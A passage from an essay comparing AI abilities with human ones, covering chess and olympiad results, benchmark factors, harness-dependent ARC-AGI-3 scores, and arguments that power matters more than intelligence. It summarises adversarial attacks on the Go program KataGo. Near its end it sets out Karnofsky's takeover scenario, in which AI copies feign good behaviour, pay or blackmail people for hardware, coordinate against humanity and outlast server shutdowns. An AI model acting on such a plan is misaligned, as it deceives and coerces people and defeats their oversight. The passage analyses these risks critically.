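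Alexander ran into the same difficulty with brains. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (five units against two).

### Why crossings might be slow

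Alexander had once found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, and in his 2017 post he tried to reconcile it with Grace's figures. He considered her point about mutations but thought it left too much unexplained. Even if mutations account for the differences between people, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

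Another possibility is that people use very little of their brains when they play chess. Alexander compares this to a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a building game. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow however fast the computer is. A poor chess player may be in the same position, while a master has learned to use more of their brain. This would explain why the first complete chess program already played like a human beginner, since beginners play about as badly as anyone can. It doesn't explain driving, which uses the eyesight and coordination that brains evolved for. Self-driving cars in 2017 still seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

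Those cars reacted faster than any driver but handled ice worse than most, so perhaps they only seemed to be at a human level because their abilities averaged out. Alexander agreed that this happens, but he was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. He illustrated this with an invented "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Three quarters of the scale from zero to Einstein then lies within the human range, and a machine that improved steadily would spend most of its time there. Alexander found the idea shocking but could not rule it out, noting that blue whales from two different oceans can differ in size by more than a bacterium and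 an elephant do.

He saw both good and bad news in this. A wide human range should mean that machines take a long time to cross it in fields such as scientific planning and politics, as they did in chess. But evolution would have had to extend intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that once a mind reaches a certain level, making it far cleverer mostly takes more of the same ingredients. Machines might then cross even a wide range quickly.

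### Yudkowsky's concession and the bet

Language models have since tested the argument, and Yudkowsky has conceded part of it. In 2025 a user on X called the tiny gap in his chart completely wrong, and he agreed that he had underestimated the distance. But he added that it was "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey", and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He later explained that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, an admission that did not concern how much room there is above Einstein.

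Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is short compared with the history of AI but very long compared with the one day in Alexander's example. The percentage also uses years to measure the width of the human range, so it depends on when AI research is taken to have begun and on how fast the field was moving at the end of the period. Nobody has shown that AI has finished crossing that range, because a model that wins mathematics contests is still not Einstein's equal.

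Yudkowsky also said that he had won a bet on the subject. His opponent, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In November 2021 they had discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. They staked only their reputations. A commenter later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

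Yudkowsky won the bet, but it is weak evidence for his chart. The bet was about when AI would reach gold, and the date does not show how fast AI improved on the way there. Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely, giving it a 16 per cent chance. Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold would raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff in AI ability from 30 to 50 per cent. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence".

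### The mathematics olympiad

The olympiad itself is better evidence than the bet, because hundreds of people sit the same paper every year and receive marks on the same scale. Contestants must be under 20. They write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProof, working with a companion program for geometry, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, although it took two to three days. General language models were well behind. None of them did well at first on the American olympiad of March 2025, a contest of similar difficulty, and shortly before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* put the best of them at two problems out of six.

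In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the IMO certified Google's score, while former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. Five human contestants got full marks that year, but no machine did.

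A year later, The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their models. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its proofs. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. So language models went from poor results in March 2025 to a tie with the top human contestants in July 2026, about sixteen months later.

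Medals can make some of these steps look larger than they were. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the first gold medals showed little new ability. Evan Chen, the American team's coach, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems. He rated the five that the models solved in 2025 from 5 to 25, and the sixth, for which neither model found even the right answer, at 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable, since they produced five complete proofs with a single submission each.

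An easy exam is a less plausible explanation for the 2026 results. The gold-medal cutoff fell from 35 points to 29, so the human contestants seem to have found the problems harder, but the best machine score rose from 35 to 42.

Some of the other perfect scores reported in 2026 deserve less weight because they come from an investor's own test of four more models, in which AI agents marked the proofs (Jurnalul, *Premieră mondială*, 2026). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) shows that such marks can be too high. Official graders gave its system 30 points, just enough for gold, where two AI-based graders had estimated about 32. Both AI graders had given credit for proofs on Problems 3 and 6 that earned one point each from the official graders.

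A model's place in the human range also depends on how people run it. For the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), researchers gave the 2026 IMO exam to five models, had other AI models audit the proofs and asked three past medallists to review the audits. One model, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's software and 32.0 in the researchers' software, which would be enough for gold. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a small model called SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO when it answered directly, and 35 when it could use more computing power to search for and correct proofs. That took it from bronze to gold without new training. People watching for warning signs could easily misjudge such a model if they tested it only on direct answers.

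### Whether the crossing sped up

Machines seem to be crossing the human range faster than they used to, at least near the top. Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006. At that pace, going from professional level (around 2200) to Carlsen's record would have taken them about 16 years. AI went from a silver medal to a perfect score at the olympiad in two years, and general language models took less time. A talented teenager and a chess professional are not at exactly comparable levels, but this mismatch is unlikely to account for the whole difference. By Yudkowsky's own figure for the whole range, language models crossed it in about five years or less, while chess programs took 49.

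However, the olympiad covers only a small part of the human range and leaves out both ends. Most secondary-school pupils could not solve even an easy olympiad problem, so nearly everyone would score about zero, and a machine could improve from the level of a weak pupil to that of a strong one without earning a point. Even among the 340 selected entrants to the American olympiad of 2026, the median score was 6 out of 42.

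How well models perform also depends on the contest. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly published competition problems, found that the leading models outperformed the top 1 per cent of human participants in the contests it covered, but scored below 40 per cent on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

At the upper end, professional mathematicians work on questions that nobody has answered, and AI systems have begun to answer some of them. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes these as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. By June, Nature was reporting that an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old Erdős problem, and that mathematicians had graded AI systems on a set of new research-level questions.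 AI systems therefore began to do some professional-level mathematics at about the time they matched the best teenagers.

If machines cross the range of human ability faster, that doesn't prove the range is narrow. Christiano had noted that investment in automated theorem proving was historically low, so a sudden increase in money and computing power could take machines quickly across even a wide range.

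Some defenders of the chart also deny that language models belong on it. They argue that these systems make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, much of it copied from people, and that a machine with intelligence of its own would still quickly surpass Einstein. They may be right, but then we can't use the chart to estimate how much warning to expect from the systems that companies are building.

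### How much warning people would get

Warning time is the width of the human range divided by the speed at which machines cross it. If chess programs had improved ten times as fast, they would have crossed the same range in about five years. A narrow enough range gives little warning at almost any realistic speed, and even a wide range gives plenty only if progress is slow.

A government that needs three years to pass a law and start enforcing it could have done so sixteen times while machines were crossing the human range in chess, but only once while they were crossing it on ImageNet. At the olympiad, language models went from poor results to perfect ones in less than a year and a half.

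If the range is narrow, safeguards have to be in place before machines reach the level of an ordinary employee. A wide range and slow progress would mean a long period in which machines are what Grace calls "proficient but not promotion material". People could investigate the machines' mistakes, and courts and regulators would gain experience with the machines. But this period would also support the gullibility claim, because a machine that stayed at the level of a competent swindler for ten years could swindle people throughout that time.

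Machines also cross the human range at different times in different skills, whether or not a single scale lies behind them all. A program can be a champion at one task and a beginner at another, so a slow crossing in chess doesn't mean a slow one in biology or persuasion. Persuasion has no Elo rating or annual olympiad to measure progress. An official who used chess as a guide to how fast machines would improve at persuasion would plan for decades, but using the olympiad would mean planning for a year or two.

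## Why human test scores are a weak yardstick for machines

An official who judges persuasive machines by chess ratings or olympiad medals is using one test score to predict another. Schools and employers often do the same with people. A firm hiring a trainee accountant may give applicants a reasoning test with no accounting in it, because people who do well on such tests usually do better in the job. This is a sensible way to predict how a person will perform, but it depends on facts about people that may not hold for machines.

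### What one score predicts about a person

The link that Spearman noticed between people's scores on different mental tests is moderately strong. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that neither score helps to predict the other and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and a woman's vocabulary score is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2 per cent. If we know nothing else about her, our best guess for her score at rotating shapes in her head is one standard deviation above average, or about the top 16 per cent. The guess will often be wrong, since vocabulary accounts for only a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the other score, but it is much better than guessing without her vocabulary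 score.

Spearman's g factor, the common element in these scores, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's test performance. Psychologists still argue about what it is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical summary of the correlations between scores from g as a single capacity in the brain that causes them. The scores could be correlated without such a capacity. Each test might draw on many small abilities, with any two tests sharing some of them, or one skill might help another develop, as when a boy who reads well finds his mathematics textbook easier to follow.

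Employers don't need to settle that argument, because they are testing people and the correlations have held up in many groups of people.

### Why the prediction can fail for a machine

Tests for people leave out skills that nearly everyone has, because testing those skills wouldn't separate the candidates. A driving theory exam, for example, doesn't check whether candidates can tell a man from a statue of a man. An image program might be unable to do this, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, so a machine could pass the exam and still lack an ability the examiners took for granted.

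Machines also have different strengths from people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) that most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Even within one kind of puzzle, what is hard for people may not be hard for machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 people attempted 400 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles' difficulty for people did not correlate with their difficulty for AI systems.

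Practice can also make test scores misleading, since a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists this among several reasons to distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It also cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. A pupil who can solve such a problem can normally still solve it when the names change.

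Finally, exams rely on the limits of human memory. Nobody can memorise a whole library, so a student who answers a wide range of hard chemistry questions has probably understood some chemistry. The same answers from a machine that has absorbed the library are much weaker evidence of understanding. On one chemistry benchmark, human experts in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent, according to the Policy Lab. The Lab thinks the gap reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

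Even when a person and a machine get similar scores, their abilities can differ. In 2015 a Microsoft program made slightly fewer mistakes on the ImageNet photographs than the trained person had. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that people mostly confused similar things, such as breeds of dog, or did not know that a category existed. The program tended to fail when a photograph required some grasp of context. A company that replaced people with the program would have about as many mistakes as before, but its staff would not have learned where to look for them.

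### The argument against a ladder of intelligence

Some writers go further and conclude from such mismatches that intelligence has no single scale running from mouse to human to superintelligent machine. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) complained that technical people picture intelligence like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a machine eventually louder than both. He compared this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish up to humans, although bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as people have.

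Kelly argued that if intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody can. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

Kelly also predicted that no single machine would do everything better than people, because engineers always face trade-offs and a tool for every job does none of them very well. This argument is weaker, because trade-offs apply when the budget is fixed, and a larger budget can improve everything at once. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and does sums faster than an old calculator.

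The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, so they must also decide how much each kind of task counts towards a single score. They argue that any such weighting is arbitrary, and that another equally plausible one would give a very different score.

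The weight given to each part of a test can decide whether a machine outscores a person. Suppose a machine scores 90 on written problems and 20 on practical ones, while a man scores 60 on both. If the two kinds count equally, the man wins by 60 to 55. If written problems make up 70 per cent of the total, the machine wins by 69 to 60, even though the scores on each part are the same.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also question why humans should set the standard. People do badly in the deep sea, cannot sense electric fields in water and cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They call themselves generally intelligent because they focus on tasks that suit them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability with mistakes that few humans would make.

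Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program badly mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid. They conclude that sceptics should not dismiss a system because of one absurd mistake, and that enthusiasts should not infer broad ability from an IQ score.

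The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who expect AI to resemble a normal human before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because that stage may never come. A system could surpass people at nearly everything important while still failing at something a child can do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel overstate their case when they follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in saying that different human skills correlate poorly. A typical correlation is 0.45 to 0.50, which is not negligible. But their point about weighting doesn't depend on this claim, because correlations among the tests that psychologists have chosen to give people don't determine how to weight every task a mind could face.

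### Beating a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo is an example of strange intelligence. By 2022 it was stronger than any human player. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won nearly all its games. The attacker's main tactic was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

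Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its trick was simple enough for a person to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. Researchers later tested three defences: this training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still win, often with variations on the same trick.

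A human champion's long winning record is good evidence that no amateur will find a simple way to win every time. KataGo's record showed only how it did against opponents who played normal Go. This bears on the chess argument, which infers that a stronger player will win however its opponent plays. People facing a hostile machine might also find a blind spot, but they might need many attempts, which were possible with KataGo because it did not resist investigation. Such blind spots are also a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI system as a guard, since an attacker would look for the one approach that works.

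### Can anything be larger than a person?

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) make fun of the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless by pretending to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They argue that "human-level largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and that a lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner. They add that a human together with a machine will always be larger than the machine alone. They submitted the spoof at the end of March 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, so it was not a reply to him.

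Contrary to these arguments, the lack of a single scale for intelligence does not rule out superintelligence or make the word meaningless. Size also has several dimensions, but a lorry exceeds a person on all of them, so it is larger however we weight them. Likewise, a machine that beat the best humans at every task would be more intelligent on any sensible measure.

The joke does not help with machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others. Such machines are like the lamp post, whose width we can't infer from its height. So Garfinkel and colleagues refute Kelly's claim that nothing could count as smarter than a human, but not the narrower claim that one test score is a poor guide to the rest.

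### A common factor among language models

A better objection to the narrower claim is that a model's score on one benchmark helps a great deal in predicting its score on another, which it would not do if machine skills were unrelated. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation between tests of 0.73, well above the human figure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* also reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models.

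Other studies, including *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), have found a dominant factor in different sets of models and tests. The shares below come from different statistical methods and are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human samples | people | varied | 40–50% |
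| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 | 74.5% of the variation the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

A large common factor takes surprisingly little to produce. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, then in the simplest form of the analysis the largest factor accounts for

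share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the total variation. Twelve tests with a correlation of 0.73 give a share of about 75 per cent. The formula contains nothing about why the tests correlate, so any cause of positive correlations would produce the factor.

One obvious cause is time, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with spelling among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date only reduced the factor's share from 74.5 per cent to about 60, and even that adjustment may remove too much, because later models really are better.

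Model size is another cause. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the models he studied mostly reflected how many parameters (adjustable numbers) each model had. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that might produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the scores, so making a model better at programming also makes it better at medicine. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. The benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

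The difference matters for safety because in a deep world, officials could take a rising programming score as a sign that persuasion was probably improving too, even if nobody had tested it. In a contingent world, they would have to test persuasion separately.

Epoch AI found evidence for the contingent world, though it acknowledges that the evidence is slight. The largest component in its analysis accounted for about half the variation, and a second, much weaker one separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to match Anthropic's priorities. Krakauer reports that the main factor's share fell from 92 to 64 per cent once companies began to release specialised reasoning models, but the lower figure comes from only four models.

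Zhu also tested whether a single score was enough to predict a model's results on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Three factors predicted those results slightly better than one under the simpler statistical methods, but worse under others. Researchers have found one, three or eight factors, depending on the models, tests and statistical rules they used.

A common factor therefore lets us predict how a model will rank against other models on similar tests, but not how it compares with people. The dogs that run fastest may also swim fastest, but a dog that outruns every human might still swim more slowly than some people. We also cannot assume that the factor extends to untested skills such as persuasion, which the test batteries used by Ilić and Gignac and by Zhu do not cover.

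Even a good ranking doesn't measure how far apart two models are. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares Epoch AI's combined index to IQ, on which a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A large rise on such an index may reflect a small gain in what a system can do, or the reverse.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games released in March 2026, avoids some of these problems because its makers built it for direct comparison with people. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

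*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a machine on each level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the machine took 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Thinking does not count as an action, so a machine can consider each move for as long as its budget allows.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

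The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that it scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent, so which company's model came out ahead depended on the harness.

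Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is the true one. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, since it treats them all alike. But the second harness gives the model something people already have, since a person playing the game remembers her earlier thoughts without writing them down. The second score may also be the better guide to danger, because a company or criminal using the model would choose whatever software worked best.

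Some kinds of help for a model would make the test meaningless. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University shows why. With a harness made by hand for a familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

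With the second harness, Astra matched or beat people at a test that every model had failed six months earlier. ARC Prize says Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. This is a real advance, and it is no longer true that machines cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability would prove. A high score alone cannot settle that for Astra, just as it could not for KataGo.

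### Scoring machines on human abilities

An examiner could measure the full range of human abilities instead of relying on one test. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their measurements on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard version of psychologists' hierarchy of abilities.

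Their scheme gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and vision. The models they scored were strong in knowledge and mathematics but very poor at storing new long-term memories. An employer would find this profile more useful than an IQ score, because it shows that a machine with a doctor's knowledge might not remember a patient it saw yesterday.

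The total score is harder to defend. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90 per cent, although it could never learn its colleagues' names. The same machine might do badly under another plausible method that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, in which failure at an important kind of task lowers the whole score. The number of abilities is also a choice, since Ilić and Gignac count about 16 at this level of the theory.

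The list itself may not suit machines. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover human intelligence, and that AI may need different ones, just as children need different tests from adults. A list of the ways people differ will omit anything that all people share and machines lack.

Krakauer also objects that in psychology, general intelligence means the correlation between abilities, not how many of them a person has. The correlation appears among weak performers as well as strong ones, so by that definition a group of mediocre models could show general intelligence. A machine could also reach the level of an educated adult on all ten abilities without providing any evidence about general intelligence.

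### What a human baseline needs

Whether a machine has passed the human level also depends on which humans took the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the Policy Lab reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Experts in the field scored 81 per cent and the best model 95. A model scoring 50 per cent would therefore be far above the non-experts and far below the experts.

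ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of human baseline can affect a score. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. The current text of *ARC-AGI-3* uses the "upper-median" player, who is near the middle of the group. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the upper-median player took 20. A machine that took 20 would score 25 per cent against the second-best player and 100 per cent against the upper-median player.

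A sound baseline therefore needs a clearly described group of people, large enough that one unusual person can't decide the result, as ImageNet's single annotator could. The people should answer the same questions as the machine and be scored the same way, and the examiners should report any differences in time, tools, practice and payment. Otherwise the machine may seem better only because the people were bored, or worse only because it could not keep notes.

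Most comparisons fall well short of this. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place models and nine levels of human expertise on four scales of ability, it had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to assume, for example, that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Its ten runs of the analysis still split into two groups that fitted the scores equally well. In six, the best models had probably passed the average human at abstract puzzles by the end of August 2026, and in the other four they had not. The Lab's estimates for long tasks on a computer were even less reliable because they relied on only a handful of human measurements.

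## The case that power, not intelligence, is what makes an AI dangerous

Even a sound human baseline shows only what a machine can do on a test. Some critics of comparing AI with humans think such tests measure the wrong thing. A brilliant prisoner in a locked cell can do less harm than a dull man with the keys to an armoury, and these critics believe the same is true of machines. They therefore think we should ask how much power an AI has rather than how clever it is.

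### Elephants, cats and emus

Ernest Davis objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that a big gain in intelligence need not bring an equally big gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase had occurred before there were any humans, with no such effect. Bostrom also compared a superintelligence's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?", since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not control the mouse's life.

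Brain growth before humans may have brought little power because power increases only when a species crosses a threshold, such as being able to speak or make complicated tools. If so, a machine somewhat cleverer than people might gain no more power than they have, or it might cross a further threshold that nobody knows about. The history of one species is too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

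Davis also thought that Bostrom exaggerated the value of speed. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. This is true of proving a theorem, but in a contest the delay can be decisive. For example, an auditor who needs ten days to trace a fraud will not stop a thief who can empty the account in one day.

Davis's broadest complaint was that Bostrom treated intelligence as virtual omnipotence, enough to outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI's 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, objected that Bostrom had claimed nothing so strong. A machine can be very dangerous without being omnipotent, and Davis agreed that a general AI could be dangerous. Most of his remedies concerned power. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run the electricity grid and the nuclear weapons, and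 any machine that might try to preserve itself to have an off switch it could not block.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used animals to make this argument in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk named after Bostrom's book. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could think hard about what cats want, but he could not make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski expected the objection that Hawking was disabled, and answered that an AI would start on a server with no body and would have to persuade people to do what it wanted. He added that even Einstein, who was able-bodied, would have had to grab the cat, and that knowing physics would not have helped him.

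In Cegłowski's last example, Australia in the 1930s sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns against the emus that were troubling its farmers. The birds scattered, and the soldiers failed.

These examples are less reassuring than they seem. A language model can talk to people, which a cat's owner can't do with a cat, and it has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Cegłowski thought a machine far more intelligent than us might be unable to think like a human, just as we can't think like a cat. That doubt is reasonable for a mind built from scratch, but weaker for a system trained on human conversation. Besides, most cats do get to the vet, because their owners control the food and the doors. The emus survived a campaign that was never very important to Australia, while people have wiped out many other species without trying. The examples support the view that intelligence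 achieves little without other means, but they give no reason to expect that a machine will lack those means.

### People and their tools

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of the argument. Like Kelly, they doubt that mice, people and machines belong on one scale of intelligence. But their main objection is that power, not intelligence, is the property that matters for AI's effects.

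People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools have made them powerful enough to alter the planet's climate. A woman with a telephone, a bank account and a search engine can do things in an afternoon that no prehistoric genius could have done in a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in this sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

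They therefore reject comparing a machine with an unaided person, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They grant that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than copy its moves, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

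In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, growing capability may give AI systems more power, and greater power may then lead to a loss of human control. Believers in superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step. They assume that a sufficiently capable system will get power somehow, so they work on making sure its goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capability from turning into power.

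People who make this case borrow several ways of limiting an AI's power from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. A bank following this rule might let an AI system draft transfers but not give it the password needed to send them. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it passes a set limit, and auditors check the system's work at intervals. They do not want a person to approve every action, because either the person soon starts approving everything without checking or a competitor with fewer scruples takes the business.

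This makes the case for safety depend on whether people withhold power. The bank's system stays weak only while the bank chooses to pay a clerk rather than give the system the password. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That seems right for errors that immediately cost the bank money, but less convincing for rare failures or harm to others.

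### Numbers in place of genius

If power is what matters, a machine could also be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that human-level systems could overpower humanity. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside vastly superior minds and considers how many AIs there would be if each could do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do.

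Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever had just trained it would therefore own enough hardware to run a great many copies:

number of copies for one year = computing used in training / computing needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky took his estimates of both quantities from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036. He estimated that there could be several hundred million copies, more than a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent hardware for more copies, and look for ways to run more on the hardware they already had.

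Karnofsky thought that turning off the servers would make things harder for the machines without stopping them. The machines could behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property they had persuaded, paid or blackmailed people to rent for them. He also didn't think it would help that many companies and governments had AI systems of their own, if those systems were willing to work together against people. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, where people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

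Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the machines want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. His argument is about what would happen next, and it depends heavily on that assumption. Several hundred million AI office workers would not be an army if they were all doing what their employers asked. Identical copies might cooperate easily, but they would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest, just as the Go program's blind spot could be exploited in game after game.

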